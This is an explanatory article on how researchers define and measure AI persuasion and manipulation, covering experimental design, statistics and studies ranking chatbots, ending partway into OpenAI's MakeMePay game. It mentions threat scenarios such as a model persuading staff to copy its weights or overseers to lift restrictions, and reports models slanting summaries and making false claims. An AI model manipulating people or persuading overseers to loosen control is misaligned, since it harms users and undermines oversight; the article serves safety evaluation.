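# Measuring how well AI persuades: goals, audiences and human baselines

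## What persuasion is and how it differs from manipulation

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what people believe or do. The system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Such a chatbot might be used by a campaign to win votes or by a fraudster to steal someone's savings. Researchers study AI persuasion mainly through experiments that compare the opinions or actions of people who have talked with a chatbot with those of similar people who have not. Some experiments also compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders.

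Government institutes, AI companies and universities do most of this work. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had studied nearly 100,000 people interacting with AI systems. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) gives two reasons for this research. First, people already report cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy belief that involve AI influence, although researchers understand the causal links poorly. Second, several of the worst scenarios in AI safety involve an AI system influencing a person. A system that could persuade an employee to copy out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or persuade its overseers to lift a restriction, would not need to defeat any technical security. Elections are another concern, and much of the earlier research was about politics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful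 Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Some writers use the word more broadly, to include force and threats, and others limit it to honest argument. The paper's definition falls between these and suits experiments, because a change of opinion on a rating scale does not show whether good or bad reasons produced it. The persuader is the human or AI that tries to change someone's mind or behavior, and the persuadee is the person they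 try to influence.

Rational persuasion works by giving someone relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is persuading rationally. The attempt rightly fails if the client examines the evidence closely and finds it weak.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. For example, a coach might persuade a client at one point and manipulate them at another by shaming them about their body. El-Sayed and colleagues use this example to point out that one conversation often contains both persuasion and manipulation, so the two are easier to distinguish in theory than in a transcript.

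Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each account has problems. If manipulation has to be hidden, guilt trips and nagging do not qualify, since the victim can hardly miss them. If it has to involve a trick, peer pressure does not qualify either. If any non-rational influence counts, the definition includes far too much, such as a graphic photograph on a cigarette packet or a clean shirt at a job interview. The working definition above includes "weakening" so that it covers nagging, which wears a person down openly. Applying it still requires judging which appeals to emotion weaken reasoning and which inform it.

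Many accounts of manipulation require a manipulator who intends to lead someone astray, and it is unclear whether a language model has intentions in that sense. One reply is that manipulation needs no intention. Another is that software can manipulate only in a looser sense, and a third blames designers who took too little care over how their system influences people. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative *outputs* as text that is likely to change beliefs or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A researcher can apply that definition to a transcript without deciding whether the model has intentions.

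Deception is the deliberate creation of a false belief. A seller deceives a buyer by saying that a car has never been in a crash when the seller knows it has. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation is the wider category because someone can exploit another person's guilt or fear without creating a false belief.

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as control by force or threats. The standard example is the robber's "Your money or your life". A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer proposes to make them better off if they agree, so most theorists do not count offering an ordinary wage as coercion. They disagree about offers to people so desperate that they cannot refuse. A chatbot that only produces text cannot use physical force, but it could make a threat.

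Nudging means arranging a choice so that people lean one way while every option stays open. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. So is a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, though people disagree about whether that nudge is also manipulation. Defenders say that something has to sit at eye level and one of the two numbers has to come first, so it isn't wrong to choose deliberately. Critics reply that influence being unavoidable doesn't excuse directing it on purpose, which seems right on this narrow point. They compare it to a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

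### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Influence can do harm in two ways. Process harm comes from the method the persuader uses. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails, because it does not respect the persuadee's ability to think a decision through. Outcome harm occurs when the persuadee comes to believe or do something that is bad for them.

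Manipulation and harm can each occur without the other. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded, by good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reverse case, in which a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner. The outcome is good, but most people would still think it better if the friend had found an honest way.

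The distinction matters for regulation and for measurement. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers who evaluate a model before its release cannot rely on this test of outcomes alone, because they cannot ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers. They can observe how the model behaves, along with small, safe stand-ins for bad outcomes, such as a poor choice with a few dollars of bonus money.

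### A chatbot that says only true things

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to buy a financial product, and it lists three real advantages but none of the risks. Its statements are all true but one-sided. Is this persuasion or manipulation?

A chatbot that supplies relevant facts but hides a sales target fails Akbulut and colleagues' added condition that rational persuasion have transparent goals, though on a quick reading it seems to meet El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Psychologists call this practice "paltering", which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. They class it as a form of deception distinct from both outright lying and passive omission.

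AI companies have written similar views into the rules for their own models. Anthropic tells its Claude models never to create a false impression, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It exempts a persuasive essay that the user requests, because both sides know that the essay is not a sincere statement of Claude's views. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, lists concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis or omission as forms of steering, and forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own.

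The essay exemption suggests the best answer, which is that the case depends on what the person being persuaded reasonably takes the chatbot to be. People expect a barrister or a campaign leaflet to leave out the other side, so they give its claims less weight. They don't do this with an adviser who appears neutral. One-sided facts are therefore rational persuasion on incomplete evidence when they come from a declared advocate, but deception, and so manipulation, when they come from a chatbot that passes for an impartial guide. This distinction is imperfect, because nobody can fully allow for a risk they have never heard of. Still, a transcript alone is not enough to judge whether a chatbot manipulated someone, because the judgment also depends on what that person had been led to expect.

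*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how current models present true facts when they have a motive, using 12 model configurations and 160 scenarios from fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario supplied six facts, three for a decision and three against it. Every model summarised the facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once in the role of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The instruction named the goal without suggesting how to pursue it. Comparing each model with its own neutral summary also addresses the objection that some fact has to come first in any summary.

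The models hardly ever dropped the unwelcome facts. The largest shift in selection for any model was about one fact in every eleven summaries. The order and wording of facts changed much more. Across pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the share in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. The wording also shifted in the institution's favour in every model tested. This measure counts changes such as writing "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900.

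When given a goal, these models are therefore subtler than the one-sided chatbot in the thought experiment. Their summaries would mostly pass checks for accuracy and completeness but would still be slanted. The scores describe the texts, not readers' decisions, so we can't tell from them how much the slant matters to a reader.

### Four things "persuasive ability" can mean

Someone who says one AI system is more persuasive than another may mean any of four quantities, and which system ranks higher can depend on which quantity they mean.

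The most common measure of persuasion is the average effect on a stated opinion. Researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, then compare those who encountered the persuader with a control group who did not. If the two groups average 58 and 50, the persuasive effect is 8 points. The same average could result from everyone moving by 8 points or from one person in ten moving by 80 and the rest not moving.

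Researchers can instead measure success at a set goal, by choosing an outcome in advance, such as signing a petition or donating, and counting how many persuadees do it. The goal can also be a change of sides. Akbulut and colleagues count a belief as "flipped" when the persuadee crosses the midpoint of the scale in the persuader's direction. By this rule, moving from 49 to 51 is a flip but moving from 10 to 45 is not, even though the second conversation changed the person's opinion far more.

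Researchers use "propensity" to mean how often a model attempts persuasion, or resorts to manipulative techniques, when it has the opportunity. Efficacy is how far those attempts change what people believe or do. A model with low propensity might still have high efficacy if it refuses nearly every request to write propaganda but is very persuasive when it complies. Google DeepMind found in its manipulation experiments that a more manipulative style does not reliably bring more success.

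Total influence depends on reach and duration as well as on the effect of each conversation. A chatbot that moves a million people by one point has shifted more opinion in total than one that moves a thousand people by twenty. Anthropic gives reach as a reason for restraint, because Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. Gausen adds that influence can build up over repeated exposure and that its severity depends on where and how a company deploys the system. Total influence is the quantity that matters most for elections and the hardest to measure. An experiment that measures the effect of one conversation provides only one of the numbers needed to estimate it.

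These quantities call for different methods. A benchmark that records how often a model refuses takes few resources to run but measures only willingness. Conversations in which a second language model plays the person being persuaded can show when manipulative behaviour emerges, but no real person is being persuaded. Logs of real use best reflect conditions outside the laboratory, but without a comparison group they rarely show what caused what. Gausen regards randomised experiments with real people as the gold standard for measuring effects on human beliefs and behaviour.

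### Randomisation and preregistration

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who meets the persuader and who goes into the control group. People who seek out a political chatbot differ from people who avoid one. They may be younger, more interested in politics or already close to changing their minds. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured, so a difference in their later opinions that is too large to be luck must come from the persuader. The result applies most directly to the people and setting studied.

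Preregistration guards against selective reporting, where a team measures many things and reports whichever one worked. Before collecting data, the researchers file a dated public plan that states their hypotheses, the number of participants, the outcomes they will measure and the analysis they will run. If a chatbot has no effect at all and the researchers test ten unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers can still add analyses they thought of later, but readers can identify these by checking the plan.

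## How an experiment measures a persuasive effect

Most experiments on AI persuasion use a pre-post design. Participants rate their agreement with a claim, have a conversation and then rate the claim again. The researchers compare them with a control group. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare AI systems with expert human persuaders, such as elite debaters and professional canvassers.

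### From the first rating to the second

Both teams recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated their agreement with a political claim from 0 to 100. The rating was the average of three questions, because any single answer contains some chance error, such as a slip of the slider. If the questions are equally reliable and their errors are independent, averaging three of them cuts the variance of that error to a third. Adding a fourth question would cut it only to a quarter. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) describes the trade-off between adding questions and adding people.

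Software then assigns each participant at random to a persuader or to the control group. The persuader defends a set position for two to ten turns. In the *Levers* study, the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answers the same three questions again.

Suppose that 1,000 people talk with a chatbot that argues for free bus travel, while another 1,000 talk with a chatbot about gardening. These are invented results:

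| Group | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free bus travel | 48 | 60 | +12 |
| Gardening (control) | 48 | 53 | +5 |

The gardening group rose by 5 points although nobody argued with them about buses. Perhaps the first questions set people thinking about fares, or a news story came out that day. The same things happened to the other group, so it would probably have risen by 5 points without any argument about buses. The persuasive effect is therefore 12 − 5 = 7 points, whereas a study without a control group would report 12. If the control group had fallen by 3 points, the effect would be 15, and a study without a control group would underestimate it.

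With random assignment, researchers could skip the first rating and compare only the second ratings, 60 and 53. They ask beforehand because people's opinions differ widely, and knowing where each person started lets them account for much of that variation. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested both designs in six studies and found similar effects, but much more precise estimates when they asked twice.

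In a larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 US adults. In one, some participants learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. Asking for an opinion beforehand roughly halved the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Getting the same precision just by recruiting more people would take four times as many participants. But asking beforehand also shrank the measured effects by 20% on average, possibly because people like to appear consistent.

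If the same shrinkage applies to AI conversations, a true effect of 10 points would be measured as 8. Nobody knows whether it does, since these experiments used short texts and changes of wording. The trade-off also depends on the size of the study, because chance error shrinks as more people take part but a 2-point bias does not. The first rating therefore helps small studies more than very large ones, though large studies still need it to see who changed sides.

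### What the control group does

A control group can have no contact with a persuader, read a static text or chat about something unrelated. The choice changes the answer.

People in a no-contact control only answer the questions twice, so the measured effect includes both the arguments and everything else that comes with a conversation, such as ten minutes of attention and the novelty of the chatbot. An active control, in which people chat about an unrelated topic, removes most of these other influences because both groups spend time typing to a partner. The expert comparison used an active control in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a neutral, non-political topic. If the control group instead reads a static text that makes the same case as the persuader, the measured effect excludes the arguments too and includes only what the back-and-forth adds.

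In the *Levers* study, a 200-word message written by the model GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion 3.6 points more than the message did. The conversation's effect is therefore about 10.5 points relative to the control group, but 3.6 points relative to the people who read the message.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared a debunking chatbot with two kinds of control. Days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, the researchers recruited 472 US adults who suspected a conspiracy. One group talked with a chatbot that tried to reduce this belief, another read a list of the known facts, and the rest had an unrelated chat. On a question about whether there was a cover-up or conspiracy,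 the debunking conversation lowered belief by 6.96 points compared with the unrelated chat, but by only 3.20 compared with the list. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller figure (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a fall of 6.44 points to a rise of 0.04, so on this question the researchers could not quite rule out that the conversation added nothing to the list. The choice of control mattered less when participants rated the theory they had described in their own words. On that measure, the conversation lowered belief by 6.95 points compared with the unrelated chat and 5.60 compared with the list.

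A campaign deciding between a chatbot and a leaflet needs a control group that reads static text. Someone who wants to know whether the arguments matter, rather than the experience of chatting, needs a control group that chats about an unrelated topic. The choice of control matters much less when one study compares two persuaders. If an AI beats the control by 12 points and a human beats the same control by 7, the AI leads by 5. If the control group had ended 2 points higher, the effects would be 10 and 5, and the AI would still lead by 5.

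### The regression model

Even with random assignment, the groups in a study rarely start with exactly the same average rating. Suppose the bus group had started at 50 and finished at 62, while the gardening group again went from 48 to 53. Comparing the second ratings gives an effect of 9 points, which counts the bus group's 2-point head start as part of the chatbot's effect. Comparing the changes gives 7, which assumes the whole head start would have lasted. A regression estimates from the data how much of it usually lasts. If people who start one point higher finish 0.8 points higher on average, the head start accounts for 1.6 points of the final difference, and the effect is 9 − 1.6 = 7.4 points.

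The expert comparison used this model for its studies of opinion:

`post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)`

The `~` sign means "is predicted from", and `post` is the second rating. The other terms work as follows:

- `pre` is the first rating. It corrects for where each person started, as in the example above.
- `issue` gives each of the ten policy issues its own average level of agreement. Without it, a persuader who happened to argue for popular policies might look more persuasive than they were.
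- `group` records whether the persuadee met an AI, a particular class of human persuader or the control chat. The control is the reference point, so the number that the model estimates for each other group is that group's persuasive effect.
- `attempt` counts the persuadee's earlier conversations, in case people become easier or harder to move with practice.
- `(1 | persuader)` lets each persuader's conversations end somewhat higher or lower than the average for their group.
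- `(1 | persuadee)` does the same for each persuadee, since some people tend to give higher second ratings than the other terms predict.

Statisticians call the last two terms random intercepts. They mainly keep the model from making its estimates look more certain than they are. In the first study, 56 elite debaters held 1,030 conversations, or about 18 each. If one debater were unusually gifted, those 18 successes would mostly be evidence about that person, but a model without the persuader term would count each as independent evidence that debaters are persuasive. The persuadee term addresses the same problem for people who took part several times.

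The model estimates one average effect for each group. To find out whether a persuader works better on some people than on others, researchers have to add an interaction term, which lets the effect of `group` vary with another variable, such as the first rating.

### Points, standardised effects and odds ratios

Points on a 0–100 scale are easy to picture, but calling them "percentage points" can mislead, because researchers also use that term for the difference between two shares, such as the shares of two groups who sign a petition.

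A standardised effect, or Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Costello and colleagues found almost the same fall on two questions, 6.95 and 6.96 points, but *d* was 0.38 for the first and 0.27 for the second. These figures imply standard deviations of about 18 and 26 points. Answers to the second question varied more, so a similar fall produced a smaller *d*.

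The value of *d* also depends on which standard deviation a study uses. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and that first and second ratings correlate at 0.8. The variation left in second ratings after accounting for the first then has a standard deviation of 15 points. An effect of 7 points gives a *d* of 0.28 when divided by 25 and 0.47 when divided by 15.

Studies with yes-or-no outcomes often report odds ratios. The odds of an outcome with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by those in the control group. An odds ratio of 0.52 means that the persuader roughly halved the odds, but the change in percentage points depends on how many people in the control group say yes. If 50% of the control group say yes, 34% of the treated group do, a fall of 16 points. If 10% of the control group say yes, 5.5% of the treated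 group do, a fall of 4.5 points.

A common formula converts an odds ratio into an approximate standardised effect:

*d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π ≈ 0.55 × ln(odds ratio)

Two of Costello and colleagues' results show why this is useful. The team surveyed participants again to see whether the debunking conversation had made them less suspicious of a later event. After the Trump experiment, the odds ratio was 0.52 for believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second assassination attempt. After another experiment, on the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, conspiracy belief about a later church shooting was 0.46 points lower on a 0–100 scale. Readers can't tell from these figures alone which effect is larger, because one is an odds ratio and the other is a difference in points.

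Converting the odds ratio gives 0.55 × ln(0.52), or a *d* of about −0.36. Dividing 0.46 points by a standard deviation of about 21 gives −0.02. The first estimate is much larger in magnitude, although its confidence interval (about −0.65 to −0.10) slightly overlaps the second's (about −0.15 to 0.11). The odds-ratio conversion assumes that opinions lie on a continuous scale and that a yes-or-no answer shows which side of a threshold a person's opinion falls on. It puts the results in the same unit, but they still differ in other ways, such as the events and the wording of the questions.

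### Uneven dropout

Dropout can undo random assignment, because researchers can compare only the people who finish. If a chatbot irritates people who disagree with it so much that they leave, the people who remain will look persuaded even if nobody changed their mind.

One remedy is to calculate how badly dropout could have distorted the result. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, introduced a method for this that researchers now call Lee bounds. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 people in the bus group finish, but only 900 of the 1,000 in the gardening group. The bus group then has 50 extra finishers, people who would have left if they had been asked to talk about gardening. Nobody knows who they are, so the method tries both extremes:

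1. Remove the 50 highest second ratings from the bus group. If all 950 finishers averaged 60 and these 50 averaged 95, the rest average 58.1. Against the control group's 53, the effect is 5.1 points, the lower bound.
2. Put those 50 back and remove the 50 lowest ratings instead. If these averaged 10, the rest average 62.8, and the effect is 9.8 points, the upper bound.

The bounds apply to people who would have finished in either group. They also require that assignment affect dropout in only one direction, a condition that fails if the bus conversation keeps some people in the study and drives others out.

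The width of the bounds depends more on how uneven the dropout is between the groups than on how much there is. Lee studied a US job-training programme, where researchers could see wages only for people who had jobs. At week 90, 54% of wages were missing, yet the bounds on the programme's effect ran only from 4.2% to 4.3%, because employment rates in the two groups were close and little had to be trimmed. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with AI, the researchers had to trim 29.3% of one group for one task. Their estimate was +0.77, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so they could not tell whether the effect was positive or negative.

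Dropout in the expert comparison was between 3.5% and 5.0%. It was uneven in two of the four studies, but the Lee bounds on the AI's lead stayed above zero. The *Levers* study lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants and used a simpler check. Its main results held when each missing second rating was filled in with the person's first. This check is milder than Lee bounds because it assumes that nobody who left had moved away from the chatbot's position.

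### Answers meant to please the researcher

Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. An active control does not remove this effect. If one group talks to a chatbot that argues for free buses and the control group discusses gardening with a chatbot, the desired answer is obvious only to the first group.

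Researchers can test whether knowing a study's purpose changes participants' responses by telling some participants more about it than others. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear weapons, describes an experiment of this kind by Mummolo and Peterson (2019), who found that the extra information had little impact on the measured effects. This is reassuring about surveys in general, but it is weaker evidence about long conversations with a persuader, where people may feel more pressure to agree.

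Researchers can also reduce this problem by measuring an action that takes money or effort, or by asking participants again much later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as a wish to please. This is a good reason to think some of the change was real, but most of the effect had faded by then, so the remaining effect doesn't show how much of the immediate change was politeness. Comparisons between persuaders are safer, since the demand effect cancels out if people are equally keen to agree with an AI and a human.

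### Scales with no room left to move

Someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points, however good the arguments are. This is a ceiling effect, and the same limit at the bottom of the scale is a floor effect. In the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found that the debunking conversation did not reduce support for political violence, but average support was only about 12 out of 100 even in the control group, so it had little room to fall.

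Ceilings can also hide differences between persuaders. If one persuader can move people by 20 points and another by 10, both will record a gain of 8 with someone who starts at 92. To avoid this, *Levers* used ten issues in its first set of conversations that were chosen partly because public support for them was moderate. This makes the measurement more sensitive, but the results then apply to issues where people have room to move. Researchers can also report effects separately for people with different initial ratings.

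### Too few issues

A chatbot might have unusually strong arguments about bus fares and weak ones about immigration, so a study of one issue cannot separate the persuader's skill from the strength of the case on that issue. The `issue` term in the regression adjusts only for differences among the issues tested, so it does not solve this problem.

The remedy is to test many issues and assign them at random. For its later conversations, *Levers* started with 611 topics from the polling company YouGov and cut them to 384. It then added 360 positions from 15 policy areas, with equal numbers leaning left and right. A final check by hand left 697, or 707 with the first ten. The expert comparison used ten issues, which is enough to show that a result does not depend on a single topic but covers much less of political debate.

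### Many outcomes tested at once

Preregistration helps guard against false positives. Costello and colleagues did not preregister their Trump experiment, but they did preregister the main analyses of the Kirk experiment, where belief fell by a similar amount (7.48 points, compared with 6.95 in the Trump experiment). This makes it less likely that they had selected a chance result from the Trump experiment.

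Statistical corrections raise the standard of evidence as the number of tests grows. They apply to p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Costello and colleagues had three groups, which allowed three comparisons between pairs of groups for each outcome. They used Tukey's adjustment, which keeps the chance of any false positive among the three comparisons at 5%.

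The expert comparison tested whether 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded changed the AI's advantage, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the results. The correction ranks the 14 p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/14, or about 0.004, the second with 0.05 × 2/14, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The researchers find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and accept that result and every one ranked before it. This is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%, a looser standard than Tukey's that suits a search through many possibilities.

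Comparing the number of statistically significant results with the number expected by chance can also help. The same team tested 318 estimates for individual human persuaders to see whether any beat the AI. Only 3 passed the usual 5% test, while about 16 would have passed by chance if the humans had all been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

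## Ranking AI systems with human and simulated audiences

Researchers can also use the design described above to rank AI systems, by giving different participants different chatbots. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 language models on 707 political issues. They also varied the models' training and instructions to find out what makes one model more persuasive than another.

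### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect on a 0–100 scale, and how large the effect was without it.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, same size | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
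| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.26 | 8.3 |
| Information about the persuadee | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The study measures a model's scale by computation. The estimate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation comes from a line fitted to 17 models. Based on that line, a hundredfold increase would add only 3.19 points. Among commercial models, the team found no reliable link between scale and persuasion (0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85). The developers of commercial models train them further in undisclosed ways, which could hide an effect of scale.

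This further training, called post-training, shapes how a model behaves in conversation. OpenAI released the two versions of GPT-4o in August 2024 and March 2025. If they are the same size, as the researchers believe, the 3.50-point gap between them must come from post-training. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

The researchers then tried two kinds of post-training of their own. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. They got better results with a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the persuadee's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the one with the highest predicted effect.

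With a reward model, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their 12 drafts were similar, which left less to choose between. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. The reward model increased it by about 32% on average in open models (2.32 points on top of 7.3).

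Prompting made the next largest difference. The team tested eight prompts, from a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible to techniques from research on human persuasion. The most effective was the information prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence and raised the effect by 27%. Two well-known techniques did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which uses sympathetic questions to draw out personal experience. Tailoring the argument to the listener, which a later section covers, never added more than one point.

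The information prompt also led the models to make more fact-checkable claims. With it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the team randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt changes other things too.

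Many of the extra claims were false. A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims from the whole study and rated 81% of them accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. The reward model lowered open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

The evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its study, suggests that a model pushed to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

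Finally, the team estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average condition.

### Comparing models from four companies

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from the leading companies in two experiments, in August and November 2025, with a total of 19,145 people. All seven models now have more capable successors, so the ranking is useful mainly as evidence of how stable such rankings are.

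Participants discussed one of two policies, a $15 federal minimum wage or lower state college fees for illegal immigrants. In the November experiment, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. The control group saw an unrelated video or a blank page, so the measured effects include any effect of chatting itself. This shouldn't change how the models rank.

The outcome was the share of people who ended up on the side the chatbot argued for, so the effects are not comparable with those in the *Levers* study, which are average movements along a scale.

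In August, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on both, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4 each came third on one issue and last on the other. In November, the order on both issues was Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.

The top and bottom of this ranking are more certain than the middle. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Grok 4 by 6.0 points in November and GPT-5 by 2.2 points. The standard error of a difference between two models was at most about 2 points, so the lead over GPT-5 could be chance.

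Half of the participants who met a chatbot met one with a plain instruction to persuade. The other half met one with the exact information prompt from the *Levers* study. Separating the two groups changes the November ranking, as this table of effects in percentage points shows:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
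| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The standard errors in this table are large, between 2.3 and 5.4 points, so the exact order within each column is unreliable. But GPT-5's drop is probably real, because GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern in August. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points with the plain prompt to 12.7 with the information prompt, and the standard errors were only about 1.2. In the *Levers* study, however, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were most persuasive with the information prompt.

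To look for an explanation, Chen, Kalla and Le had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was exceptionally likely to urge people to act, for example by signing a petition or calling their state representative. Attitudes changed more in conversations with more of this urging. Citing sources and numbers, which the information prompt encourages, had almost no association with attitude change.

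This explanation is tentative. A chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person has already started to agree, so that the change of mind leads to the call to action rather than the reverse. Chen, Kalla and Le also covered only two issues, while the *Levers* study covered 707, so facts may have added less on those two.

### Why a single score can mislead

A persuasion score therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt and round of training. Suppose a regulator had tested these four models in November 2025 using only the information prompt, a reasonable choice because it was the best of the eight prompts in the *Levers* study. GPT-5 would have looked like the least persuasive of the four, but a campaign that simply told it to persuade people would have had nearly twice the effect the regulator measured.

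Training causes a similar problem. A test of Llama-3.1-8B as released would not measure what the model can do with a reward model attached. Anyone who downloads the weights can attach one, and no later test by the developer would detect the change.

Refusals can also hide how persuasive a model could be. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for its o1 model, describes a test in which people saw two short political messages from different models and chose the more persuasive one. The finished o1 refused to write such messages, so OpenAI left it out of the ranking. A version from before safety training won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. If OpenAI had counted refusals as failed persuasion, the finished model would have ranked last, but someone who got around its refusals would have had a model about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

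OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one-time measurement of a capability as a lower bound on what a model can do. It calls for tests with the best available tools and with a version of the model that rarely refuses.

Trying many prompts and reporting the best result errs in the other direction, by overestimating the effect. Suppose ten prompts all have a true effect of 10 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 12.3 because of sampling error alone. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining every method, they avoided this overestimate by using one part of the data to choose the most persuasive conditions and another to measure their effect.

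Testing many prompts on people is expensive. If a study needs 1,000 participants to measure one combination of model and prompt, ten models with eight prompts each would need 80,000. Automated tests are attractive mainly because they avoid this expense by using a language model in place of the person being persuaded.

### OpenAI's games and forum test

OpenAI used two games of this kind. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o always plays the mark, who has just received $100 and has instructions to be rational about spending it. The con artist tries to get the mark to pay, and the two models play 1,000 times.

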